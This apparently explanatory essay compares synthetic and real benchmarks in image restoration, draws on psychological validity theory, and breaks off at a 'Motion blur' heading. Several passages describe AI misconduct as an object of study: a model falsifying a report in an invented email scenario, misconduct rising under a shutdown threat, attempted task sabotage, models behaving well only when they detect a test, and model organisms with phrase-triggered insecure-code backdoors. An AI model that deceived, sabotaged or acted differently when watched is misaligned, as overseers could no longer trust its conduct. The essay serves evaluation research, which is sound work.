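# When synthetic tests mislead about how AI models behave in the real world

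## Why image restoration and AI safety both rely on artificial tests

An image restoration model estimates how a damaged picture looked before the damage. The damage, called degradation, may be grainy noise from a camera sensor, blur from a moving hand, lost resolution, rain or haze. Photography, medical imaging and satellite imaging all use restoration models, and most recent ones are neural networks that learn the task from examples. For many years, researchers tested these models mainly on clean pictures that they had damaged themselves. AI safety researchers often use artificial tests too. They place a language model in an invented situation and record what it does, or they deliberately train a model to misbehave and study the result. In both fields, the findings matter to outsiders only to the extent that they hold in conditions researchers didn't create.

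The noise-removal network DnCNN outperformed an older method, BM3D, on artificial noise but did worse on real photographs. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, trained DnCNN on 400 grey pictures with artificial noise and tested it on 68 others. At a medium noise level it scored 29.16 decibels (dB), where higher is better. BM3D, a 2007 method that finds similar patches within a picture and filters them together, scored 28.57. The colour version of DnCNN also beat the colour version of BM3D. For real photographs, *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2018) lists 32.43 dB for DnCNN and 34.51 for BM3D on the Darmstadt Noise Dataset, and 37.49 against 39.84 on another set.

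The comparison was not quite even, because BM3D received the noise level of each Darmstadt photograph as an input and DnCNN did not. BM3D had the same advantage in the artificial test and still lost, but the advantage may matter more on real noise. FFDNet, another network built for artificial noise, also receives the noise level, and it scored 34.40 dB on the Darmstadt photographs, almost the same as BM3D. So a good part of DnCNN's deficit may come from misestimating how much noise was present. Even so, the lead that neural networks had over BM3D on artificial noise did not carry over to the real photographs.

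### How researchers model damage

A general description of degradation is

y = D(x) + n

where x is the clean image, D is the degradation, n is noise and y is the image that someone actually observes. A restoration model works backwards from y to x. Many different clean images could have produced the same y, so the model also has to rely on what it has learned about how pictures usually look. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and they call the step from x to y the forward model. For each type of damage, researchers have settled on a simple forward model that a computer can run in moments.

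For noise removal, D leaves the picture unchanged and only n matters. The computer adds a random number to each pixel, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each draw is independent of the others and of the picture. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (Plötz and Roth, 2017) explains that in real photographs, part of the noise comes from the random arrival of light particles at the sensor, and the variance of this part grows with brightness. The camera then estimates missing colour values from neighbouring pixels, adjusts the tones and often compresses the file. Guo and colleagues point out that this processing links the noise at one pixel to the noise at its neighbours and across colours.

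Super-resolution models estimate a large, detailed image from a small one. The small image is usually made by bicubic downsampling, which computes each pixel as a fixed weighted average of nearby pixels in the large image. In *Real-ESRGAN*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021) observe that most methods assume exactly this operation, while real low-quality images have usually been altered in many more ways. They describe a fuller model that blurs the image, then shrinks it, adds noise and finally applies JPEG compression. (Because compression comes after the noise, the formula above is only shorthand for this case.) A phone picture that people edit, upload and share may go through such a sequence several times.

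Blur from movement needs a more elaborate simulation, because a walking person smears while the wall behind stays sharp. In *Deep Multi-scale Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Scene Deblurring*, Nah, Kim and Lee (2016) filmed scenes at 240 frames per second and averaged between 7 and 13 consecutive frames. This imitates a shutter that stays open while things move, and the middle frame serves as the sharp original. The average should apply to the light that reached the sensor, not to the stored pixel values, so they first undid the camera's tone adjustment, using a standard approximation because they did not know the true one. The common simulation of rain is cruder. A program draws a layer of bright, roughly parallel streaks and adds it to a dry photograph.

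### The missing original

To score a restoration model, researchers compare its output with the clean image. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the pixels of the output and those of the reference. MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, usually 255. If an image differs from its reference only by noise with a standard deviation of 10, the MSE is 10², or 100, and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255² / 100), or about 28.1 dB. With a standard deviation of 2.74, the MSE is about 7.5 and the PSNR is about 39.4 dB. A difference of 10 dB corresponds to a tenfold difference in MSE, so DnCNN's lead of 0.59 dB over BM3D on artificial noise means about 13 per cent less squared error, and its deficit of 2.08 dB on the Darmstadt photographs means about 60 per cent more. Zhao,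 Gallo and colleagues (2015) note in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* that PSNR agrees poorly with human judgements of image quality.

The formula needs a reference, but a real damaged photograph doesn't come with one. For a noisy photograph, the reference would be the picture the sensor would have recorded without noise. The nearest substitute is a second photograph of the same scene, taken at low sensitivity with a longer exposure. When Plötz and Roth took such pairs, they had to correct for moving objects, changes in the light, tiny vibrations and inexact exposure control. Another substitute is the average of hundreds of shots of a motionless scene, which Guo and colleagues describe as expensive and prone to come out too smooth. Neither method worked for motion blur, because the scene changes before anyone can photograph it again, and Nah and colleagues wrote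 that no real pairs were available for training.

A simulator, which is any procedure that produces artificial test conditions, avoids this trouble. In image restoration, the researcher keeps a clean picture as the reference, uses the simulator to damage a copy, and can repeat this for as many pictures as storage allows. A test set made this way is a synthetic benchmark.

Researchers still use artificial noise, and not only for convenience. In 2026 the organisers of a denoising contest at NTIRE, a regular workshop on image restoration, again chose independent Gaussian noise, with σ = 50. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* that this standard condition makes the comparison fair and lets them attribute gains to better methods. Laboratory scientists use the same reasoning when they hold everything fixed except the thing under study.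 At that noise level the damaged images start at about 14 dB. The winning entry reached 29.90 dB, and less than 0.03 dB separated the top four teams.

However, the contest's fixed noise level is much higher than that of most photographs. The noisy Darmstadt images averaged 39.38 dB as raw sensor data, which corresponds to the σ of 2.74 given above. After conversion to ordinary colour images, they averaged 29.98 dB, equivalent to a σ of about 8, so the contest noise is roughly six times as strong. Plötz and Roth had already noted in 2017 that most papers tested at σ = 10 or more, which they attributed mostly to historical habit.

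### One simulator, two jobs

A simulator can supply data for training a model, for testing it, or for both. Wang and colleagues trained their super-resolution model entirely on simulated damage and then tested it on real pictures. A poor simulator would produce a poor model, but testing on real pictures can expose the problem. *RealRestorer* (2026) describes a restoration model trained on about a million simulated samples. Its score on RealIR-Bench, a benchmark for real-world restoration, rose at first and then fell as the simulated training continued. The score recovered and passed its earlier peak after the developers switched to about 100,000 samples with real damage.

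Many benchmarks use one simulator to make both the training and the test images. Nah and colleagues divided their 3,214 image pairs into 2,103 for training and 1,111 for testing. This split prevents a network from scoring well by memorising particular pictures, but not by learning a regularity that runs through all 3,214 pairs. If a simulator always adds noise independently at each pixel, for example, a network can learn to treat isolated speckle as noise and anything that extends over several neighbouring pixels as part of the picture. This rule works on every training and test image, so the network's score is high. In a processed photograph, however, the noise does extend over neighbouring pixels, and the network leaves it in. The synthetic test could not have revealed this because it contains no image on which the rule fails. *When AWGN-based Denoiser Meets Real Noises* (2019) shows outputs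 for real photographs that fit this account but do not prove it. DnCNN's results remain noisy, while FFDNet's are too smooth.

Mathematicians called this mistake an "inverse crime" well before neural networks dominated the field. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines it as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to produce artificial data and to invert them. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection to their own comparison of loss functions, the formulas for error that a network learns to minimise, because a single process had made both their training and test images. They argued that a different simulator might lower every score but should not change how the loss functions compared with one another. As a check, they increased the blur in their super-resolution test, and all the scores fell by similar amounts. Their own loss function stayed in first place, but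 two standard ones, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, changed places. On a similarity index whose maximum is 1, ℓ₁ had led by 0.9826 to 0.9816 and now trailed by 0.9744 to 0.9748. These margins are tiny, so the check supports their argument for the top-ranked loss function, but less securely for the order of the rest.

Researchers still use checks of this kind. *AdjointFlow* (2026) presents a method for problems such as working out the shape of a hidden object from the waves it scatters. Its developers trained it on data from one numerical solver and tested it on data from less precise ones. Performance barely changed, except on one standard test image at the coarsest setting. This is reassuring about numerical shortcuts, but all the solvers approximate the same physics, so the check cannot detect an error in that physics.

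A study of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows how large the hidden error can become. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, from which a program computes the picture, and a good program needs only a fraction of the measurements. Public databases contain few raw measurements, so researchers often download finished pictures and calculate artificial measurements from them. The scanner has already processed those pictures, commonly enlarging them by padding the measured frequencies with zeros. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) started from raw data and applied the padding themselves to isolate its effect. When they trained and tested three methods on data with twofold padding, a common default, the measured error was 26 to 42 per cent lower than on unpadded data, because the padding had made the problem easier. A network trained on padded data performed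 up to 47 per cent worse on unpadded data. The usual score did not reveal this, because the reference picture had gone through the same processing as the input.

### Invented situations and deliberately faulty models

In a safety evaluation, researchers try to find out how an AI model will act when it could do harm, such as whether it will deceive its users, sabotage a task or resist correction. They often observe the model in an invented situation, called a constructed scenario. For example, they might give a language model written instructions and the job of handling email for a fictional company, with an inbox of invented messages and software tools that affect nothing outside the test. According to one message, the company can meet a target only by falsifying a report. The researchers run the scenario many times, read the records and count the runs in which the model falsifies the report.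 The company, inbox and tools together make up the simulator.

Researchers build such scenarios for reasons similar to those for adding noise to clean pictures. Serious misconduct may be rare in ordinary use. If a model does something once in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a case. A scenario that supplies the motive and the opportunity can bring out the behaviour in an afternoon. Waiting for it to happen may also be dangerous, because the first real case could be a deleted database or a successful fraud. Some of what researchers want to find is also hidden. A model that conceals its aims may leave a record much like an honest model's, just as a noisy photograph contains no copy of its clean original.

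In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, so that they can study hidden faults or test methods for finding them. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species. For example, AI safety researchers might train a model to write secure code in general but insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. They then give the model to a second team, who don't know about the phrase, and see whether that team can find the fault. Because the first team put the fault there, they know the right answer and can count successes, misses and false alarms. Simulated noise has the same advantage and the same weakness. A fault that researchers train into a model may differ from one that develops unnoticed in ordinary training, just as computer-generated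 noise differs from the noise of a real sensor.

Unlike image restoration, AI safety has no agreed formula like PSNR for the distance between a model's conduct and good conduct, so somebody has to decide what counts as deception. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a denoiser cannot do. But the distinction between using a simulator to train a model and using it to test one applies to both fields. A developer can use invented scenarios to train a model to behave well and then use more of them to check that it does. If the same writers or text-generating program produced both sets, the model may have learned to behave well only in scenarios of that style, and a good score would not measure its conduct in other situations.

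## What links a test score to a claim about the world

Psychologists faced a version of this problem decades ago, when schools coached pupils for intelligence tests. A coached pupil's higher score still measures what people take it to measure if the pupil also reasons better in class, but not if the pupil has only become better at taking tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, borrowed this distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen when they set out how researchers can justify their interpretation of a score.

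### Testing for a quality nobody can observe

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "construct" for a quality, such as anxiety, that psychologists cannot observe directly but expect to affect how people answer a test. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Honesty in a language model is a construct. A researcher can count a model's false statements, but still has to argue that the count reflects dishonesty and not, say, ignorance.

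Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But a psychologist who thinks X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, for instance that ambitious students score high and also dread failure. In later studies in the example, X also turns out to correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern much better than ambition.

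The argument relies on a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. A theory of honesty in AI models might predict that an honest model admits its mistakes and describes its work the same way whether or not anyone will check. When a prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong". Suppose a model never deceives anyone in tests and then deceives a customer. We can't tell from the failure alone which link is wrong. The tests may have measured something other than honesty. The theory may be wrong, because honesty may not be a single stable quality in language models. Or the researchers may have run the tests badly, perhaps with broken tools that made deception impossible.

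A test can become more trustworthy than the standard researchers first used to check it. People originally judged heat by touch, and the expansion of mercury interested them because it roughly matched what they felt. But different observers agreed on thermometer readings, and the readings revealed regularities that touch could not, such as steady melting points. Physicists now trust thermometers over touch. AI safety researchers have no such instrument for honesty and still check their tests largely against human judgement.

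Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) broadened the idea by defining validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation and not to a test. For example, a contest with artificial noise may strongly support the claim that one network removes independent Gaussian noise better than another, but give very little support to the claim that it is the better choice for a phone camera.

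Some specialists think Messick's concept of validity covers too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns. Shepard (2016) would organise validation research around particular uses, because a test's purpose shapes its design from the start. Cizek's distinction is useful for AI whatever terms one prefers, because good evidence that a model deceives users in 2 per cent of cases does not settle whether a company should release it.

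### Kinds of evidence

Content validity is the extent to which the items in a test represent the whole range that the researcher cares about. Cronbach and Meehl establish it by defining that range and sampling from it systematically. A benchmark for cleaning up phone photographs would need pictures of dim rooms as well as daylight scenes, taken on several phones because sensors differ. A deception test would need to include misleading omissions, false progress reports and outright lies, rather than a hundred variations on one falsified report.

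Researchers establish criterion validity by comparing test scores with a criterion, an independent measure of the outcome they care about. For a synthetic denoising benchmark, the criterion could be error on paired real photographs. For a safety scenario, it could be how often the released model misbehaves with customers. But the criterion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating, then learning that the psychiatrist was influenced by seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter. Incident reports from a released model are similarly weak because they include only the misconduct that somebody noticed.

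If two different methods measure the same construct, their results should agree, which is called convergent validity. PSNR and a panel of human viewers should rank the same denoisers highest if both measure faithfulness to the original scene. If an email scenario measures a general willingness to deceive, the models that deceive most in it should also deceive most in a negotiation exercise written by other researchers. Agreement between two tests with the same authors, format and grader is weaker evidence, because those shared features could produce the agreement.

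Discriminant validity requires that a score not merely track something other than what the test is meant to measure. A program should not score higher for recovered detail merely by exaggerating edges, nor a model for honesty merely by refusing more requests. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on how much of the variation in a score is relevant. Suppose that creativity has, by definition, nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with laboratory problems that call for creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36 per cent. The relevant share then lies between 36 and 84 per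 cent. Researchers now apply related statistics to the scores of many AI models.

Messick names two general faults that such evidence can expose. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. Messick warned that the second fault matters especially in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because a rich context contains clues. In a safety scenario, if every message in an inbox leads towards the same temptation, a model may detect that the situation is an exercise and behave well for that reason. Irrelevant difficulty can also make a model look better behaved than it is. If the software tools are hard to use, a clumsy model may try to sabotage a task and fail, and a grader who looks only at the outcome will count this as good conduct.

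Cronbach and Meehl also mention experiments in which people taking a test are told either to answer truthfully or to look good to an employer. If the scores change a lot with the instructions, they are weak evidence of how a person typically behaves. The same limit applies when a language model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem AI researchers call evaluation awareness.

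### From score to decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature gave more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence to collect. He proposed deriving the evidence needed from the details of the interpretation. In later work, he separated the inferences involved into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For a test under artificial conditions, the argument runs:

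score → performance under the simulator → performance in real conditions → decision

A researcher who uses the score to estimate performance under the simulator must assume that the scoring is correct and that the sample is large and varied enough. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs of a scenario, for example, still has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no misconduct in 100 runs. In image restoration, researchers make the same inference when they use the average over a few dozen test pictures to estimate the average over all the pictures that the simulator could damage.

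The move from the simulator to real conditions rests on a different assumption, that whatever the simulator leaves out does not affect the result or affects it by a known amount. DnCNN outperformed BM3D in the simulator but not in real conditions. The usual terms for discussing this problem, internal and external validity, come from Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley's 1963 guide to experimental design. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the observed difference. Huitt, Hummel and Kaeck (1999), in *Internal and External Validity*, add that it depends on how well the researchers ran the study. External validity concerns which other subjects, settings and times the finding holds for. For example, researchers might add a threat of shutdown to a scenario, keep everything else fixed and see a model's misconduct rise from 5 to 30 per cent. With enough runs, they could be confident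 that the threat caused the rise. They would need other evidence to conclude that it has the same effect in a real company or on the next version of the model.

The final step assumes that the expected performance is good enough for the purpose. An image denoiser with a low average error may be fine for holiday photos but dangerous in a hospital if it occasionally erases a faint tumour from scans. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations and has ten million a day, its developer should expect about ten cases daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model does in those cases and on what people would use instead.

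Strengthening one step does not strengthen the others. Researchers who run a scenario 10,000 times instead of 100 can measure the model's behavior in it far more precisely, but they learn nothing new about how well the scenario represents real work.

### Level, ranking and direction

A synthetic result can match the real one in three ways. The two agree in level if the values are the same, in ranking if the models come out in the same order, and in direction if a change, such as a new safeguard, moves both results the same way. In the invented example below, researchers measure how often three models misbehave before and after adding a written warning to the models' instructions.

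| Model | Test, before | Test, after | Real use, before | Real use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 12% | 6% | 5% |

The test gets only the direction of the warning's effect right. The warning reduces misconduct by every model, both in the test and in real use, but the test rates are far too high and the order of the models is reversed. A company that used the test to decide whether to add the warning would choose correctly, at least if the warning had no drawbacks, but if it used the test to choose a model, it would pick C, the worst of the three in practice.

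Denoisers can rank the same on artificial noise and real photographs even when their scores differ. For example, three denoisers might score 35, 33 and 31 dB on artificial noise but 30, 29 and 28 dB on real photographs. The ranking can also change when the scores are nearly the same. If two denoisers score 30.1 and 30.0 dB on artificial noise and 30.0 and 30.1 dB on real photographs, each score changes by only 0.1 dB, but the order switches. Zhao and colleagues needed only the ranking to match for their comparison of loss functions.

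Psychologists have checked how often laboratory and field results agree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a 1999 comparison by Craig Anderson and colleagues, which used 21 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) to cover 38 topics and found a lot of agreement. Greg Mitchell later repeated the comparison with a larger sample. He also found substantial agreement overall, but it varied widely between branches of psychology, and some effects from social psychology reversed direction outside the laboratory. Good average agreement across a discipline is therefore weak support for any single finding.

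### What an artificial experiment can establish

Many psychology experiments take place in settings unlike ordinary life, and critics often dismiss them for that reason. In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), the psychologist Douglas Mook replied that these critics often misunderstand the experiments' purpose. Experimenters may not be trying to predict events outside the laboratory. They may instead be testing a theory's prediction about what will happen inside it. An artificial experiment can also show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When experimenters do generalise, an artificial setting sometimes strengthens their conclusion.

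Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which began in the 1950s, illustrates the argument. As Popular Science recounts, Harlow wanted to test the behaviourist claim that food matters more than affection. He separated infants from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, a bare wire figure that held bottles of milk and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth figure. No monkey in the wild faces this choice, but a more natural experiment would have been less informative because a real mother provides both food and comfort. The result counts against the behaviourist claim even if these monkeys were not typical.

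Other researchers defended artificial experiments around the same time. Calder, Phillips and Tybout argued in *Beyond External Validity* (1983) that external validity matters less when the aim is to test a theory. Berkowitz and Donnerstein wrote in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that experiments are for testing causal hypotheses, not for estimating how common something is in a population. They also thought that the meaning people give to a laboratory situation matters more than its surface realism. This also applies to language models, since a model may treat a very lifelike scenario as fiction.

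Mook's argument defends safety research that aims to show a behaviour is possible. If a developer says that its model will never deceive the people who oversee it, one well-documented case in an invented office refutes the claim, however contrived the office is. The case also gives other researchers a specific behaviour to look for and test remedies against. Similarly, if a safety check misses the fault in a model organism, that shows the check can miss such a fault.

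Even a claim about possibility needs construct validity. If the instructions asked the model to play a dishonest clerk, a false report may be evidence of obedience rather than of the deception the developer ruled out. The argument also doesn't support a clean result as strongly, because a model that behaves well in fifty scenarios may misbehave in the next one.

Nor does Mook's argument support claims about how often a behaviour will occur. The rate of misconduct in use is

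rate = Σ P(s) × P(misconduct | s)

where the sum runs over every situation s that the model meets, P(s) is the share of conversations in which that situation arises, and P(misconduct | s) is the chance of misconduct when it does. A constructed scenario provides, at best, an estimate of the last term for one kind of situation. If a model misbehaves in 60 per cent of runs and the situation arises in one conversation in a thousand, it contributes 600 cases per million conversations. If the situation arises once in ten million, it contributes 0.06. The test result is identical in both cases.

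This doesn't mean that researchers should make every scenario as realistic as possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on ecological validity, or resemblance to everyday conditions, warns against rashly rejecting research as unrealistic and recommends considering several dimensions of realism separately. For example, an email scenario may have convincing software and colleagues but a far-fetched plot. That plot is a serious weakness if the test is meant to estimate how often a behavior occurs, but it may not matter at all if the test is meant to show what the model can do.

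### How benchmark developers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the developers of language-model benchmarks support their interpretations of the results. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522, and human reviewers selected the final 445. The 29 reviewers used the same list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

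Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined the ability or quality they wanted to measure, but about half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 per cent used only constructed ones, such as questions about fictional conversations. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 per cent of papers, and 16.0 per cent reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

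Bean and colleagues' appendix lists only 23 benchmarks, about 5 per cent of the total, whose developers compared results with those from a more realistic setting. This is the figure most relevant to artificial tests. The paper reports that 31.2 per cent of papers made such a comparison, but the appendix separately lists 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Outright overstatement seems to have been less common, since the reviewers found each paper's claims consistent with its own definition in all but 18 cases.

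Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who develop benchmarks. Developers should define what they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether models have seen the test items in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. Bean and colleagues illustrate the advice on representative tasks with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it is poor evidence that the model can handle awkward numbers.

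They also apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because material from the original set had entered their training data.

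The review omits benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed 46 of them, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more fundamental limit is that the reviewers assessed what developers wrote about their tests. A benchmark may predict real performance well even if its paper never mentions validity, and a careful justification doesn't guarantee that it will. Checking this requires running the same models under real conditions and comparing the results.

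## Restoration models tested on artificial and real damage

Image restoration researchers have compared how models perform on artificial and real damage since at least 2014. They photograph a scene twice, once with the damage and once with as little of it as possible, and then run existing models on the damaged picture. A collection of such pairs is called a paired real benchmark. Models usually score differently on real photographs than on simulated damage. Their ranking has stayed the same in some comparisons and changed in others, partly because of how researchers set up the models.

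### Noise

Anaya and Barbu (2014), in *RENOIR*, photographed 120 motionless, dimly lit scenes, 40 with each of three cameras (a phone, a compact camera and a single-lens reflex). They usually took about four pictures of each scene. The first and last were long exposures at low sensitivity, and the ones in between were shorter exposures at high sensitivity, which made them noisy. If the two long exposures differed too much, something had moved or the light had changed, so they discarded the scene. Otherwise, they used the average of the two as the reference.

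They ran six denoisers on the noisy photographs. Three had matched or beaten BM3D on grey pictures with artificial noise: a simple neural network called MLP, a statistical method called opt-MRF, and a version of non-local means, which averages similar patches. On the real photographs, BM3D came first with every camera, averaging 36.36 dB against 35.09 for opt-MRF, 34.30 for MLP and 33.59 for non-local means. The untreated photographs averaged 25.71 dB, so all the methods removed a lot of noise.

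BM3D's lead of 1.27 dB could be partly due to how Anaya and Barbu ran the comparison. They used a version of BM3D designed for colour pictures, while the other methods cleaned each colour channel separately. For both BM3D and opt-MRF, they picked the noise setting that worked best on these photographs, but they tried six settings for BM3D and two for opt-MRF. The choice of score also mattered. On SSIM, an index of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, the untreated photographs averaged 0.989 and BM3D's output 0.985, which would mean that denoising had made the pictures slightly worse. Anaya and Barbu were unsure how to interpret this.

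The Darmstadt Noise Dataset, which Plötz and Roth published three years later, contains 50 scenes from four cameras, ranging from a phone to a camera with a professional-size sensor. They cut 1,000 test pieces from these scenes and ran eight denoisers on three versions of them: raw sensor data, raw data first transformed to make the noise look Gaussian, and finished colour images in the common sRGB format. The table gives the average scores in decibels. The first two columns compare raw data with raw data, so their scores cannot be compared with those in the last column.

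| Denoiser | Raw data | Transformed raw data | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| EPLL | 46.34 | 46.85 | 33.51 |
| WNNM | 46.29 | 47.10 | 34.44 |
| FoE | 45.77 | 44.11 | 34.49 |
| K-SVD | 45.53 | 46.86 | 36.55 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |
| NCSR | 42.86 | 47.06 | 33.81 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| No denoising | 39.38 | 39.38 | 29.98 |

BM3D did best overall, although researchers had thought that WNNM, NCSR and TNRD outperformed it. TNRD, a trained method that works somewhat like a neural network, failed most strikingly. On finished images it scored 29.92 dB, slightly below the 29.98 dB of the unprocessed noisy images, yet it gained more than 5 dB on raw data from the same photographs. TNRD had trained on noise that was independent at every pixel, but the noise in a finished image is not independent between pixels.

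The middle column shows how much the result depends on preparation. In raw data, the variance of the noise at a pixel with true brightness y is approximately

σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

where β₁ and β₂ depend on the camera and its sensitivity setting. Most denoisers, however, assume the same noise everywhere. Taking the square root of each pixel value largely solves this problem. If β₂ is small, the noise has a standard deviation of about √(β₁y). A small change in y changes √y by 1/(2√y) times as much, so after the transformation the standard deviation is

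√(β₁y) × 1/(2√y) = √β₁ / 2

which no longer depends on brightness. Plötz and Roth used a refined version that also allows for β₂, ran the denoisers and then reversed the transformation.

NCSR rose from 42.86 to 47.06 dB, which moved it from seventh place to third and within 0.08 dB of BM3D. Its poor score on raw data is therefore weak evidence of how well it separates noise from detail, because it was not designed for that kind of noise and a simple conversion fixed most of the problem. Only FoE got worse. Plötz and Roth had already given it a description of how the noise varied with brightness when they ran it on raw data, so it had less to gain.

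BM3D also lost two comparisons. K-SVD beat it by almost 2 dB on finished images, and WNNM beat it by 37.97 dB to 37.95 when Plötz and Roth denoised the transformed raw data and then converted the results to finished images. The finding that newer methods had not surpassed BM3D on real photographs is therefore fairly solid, but several of them roughly equalled it when the data was suitably prepared. TNRD and MLP remained about 1.4 dB behind even on transformed data. A training mismatch can explain MLP's result, since its available versions were trained for noise with standard deviations of 10, 25 and 35, and the Darmstadt photographs averaged about 2.74. That explanation doesn't apply to TNRD, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it to cover the range of real noise levels.

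The usual test noise, with a standard deviation of 10 or more, is too strong for typical Darmstadt photographs, but not for every real photograph. Noise in the noisy RENOIR pictures averaged between 11.7 and 19.2, depending on the camera. The long exposures that served as RENOIR's clean pictures averaged between 2.6 and 3.7, about as noisy as a typical noisy Darmstadt photograph. This comparison is rough because the two teams scaled brightness differently, but a denoiser for dim rooms needs a different test from one for daylight.

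### Super-resolution

Training super-resolution models on simulated data removed most of their advantage over simple interpolation but did not change their ranking. For *Toward Real-World Single Image Super-Resolution*, Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2019) made pairs of real photographs with a zoom lens. They photographed each scene at a focal length of 105 mm for a detailed picture, then at 50, 35 and 28 mm, so that the same objects took up fewer pixels. Their dataset, RealSR, contains 595 pairs from 234 scenes, taken with two cameras.

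Cai and colleagues trained three networks, VDSR, SRResNet and RCAN, on three kinds of data: images shrunk by bicubic downsampling, images with more varied simulated damage, and the real pairs. They trained separate models to enlarge pictures two, three and four times, which made 27 models in all, and tested each one on real photographs. As a baseline they used bicubic interpolation, which enlarges a picture by a fixed formula.

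At fourfold enlargement, interpolation scored 27.99 dB. Of the three networks trained on bicubic data, VDSR scored 28.03 dB, a gain too small to notice, SRResNet scored 28.09, and RCAN, which has more than 400 layers, scored 28.28. Training on real pairs instead raised their scores to 28.63, 28.67 and 28.88, respectively. Training on the more varied simulation gave each network a score only 0.03 dB higher than training on bicubic data.

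From worst to best, the networks ranked VDSR, SRResNet, RCAN at all three enlargements and with all three kinds of training data. Researchers had introduced them in the same order, each as an improvement on simulated images, so someone who used simulated tests to choose a network would have chosen correctly. But a leaderboard that compares networks under one simulator can't show that the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of network. VDSR trained on real pairs beat RCAN trained on simulated ones by 0.35 dB.

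The real training pairs had an advantage because they came from the same two cameras as the test photographs and had gone through the same alignment program. The networks could therefore learn regularities that other photographs lack. To check, Cai and colleagues trained networks on one camera's pairs and tested them on the other's. At fourfold enlargement of Canon photographs, RCAN scored 29.46 dB after training on Canon pairs and 29.04 dB after training on Nikon pairs, compared with 28.31 dB for interpolation. Changing the camera removed a little over a third of the gain over interpolation. The average loss across all conditions was smaller, about 0.3 dB, so most of the benefit of real pairs carried over to a camera of the same general type.

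It may carry over less well to other kinds of picture. In *How Real is Real*, Deviyani, Hoplamaz and Paul (2022) collected low-resolution images from 35 kinds of source, including phones, drones, microscopes and television broadcasts. These images had no detailed originals, so 30 people chose the best of five models' outputs for one picture from each source. The overall winner was a network called RealSR, which is unrelated to Cai and colleagues' dataset of the same name. Its developers had trained it on images damaged with blur and noise estimated from phone photographs. It received 21 of the 30 votes for a phone picture but only 7 for a picture from Google Street View, behind two rivals with 10 and 9. With only one picture per source, the drop may be due to that particular picture. Still, the result is a reason to ask which real images a model has succeeded on before calling it good at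 real-world super-resolution.

### Motion blur

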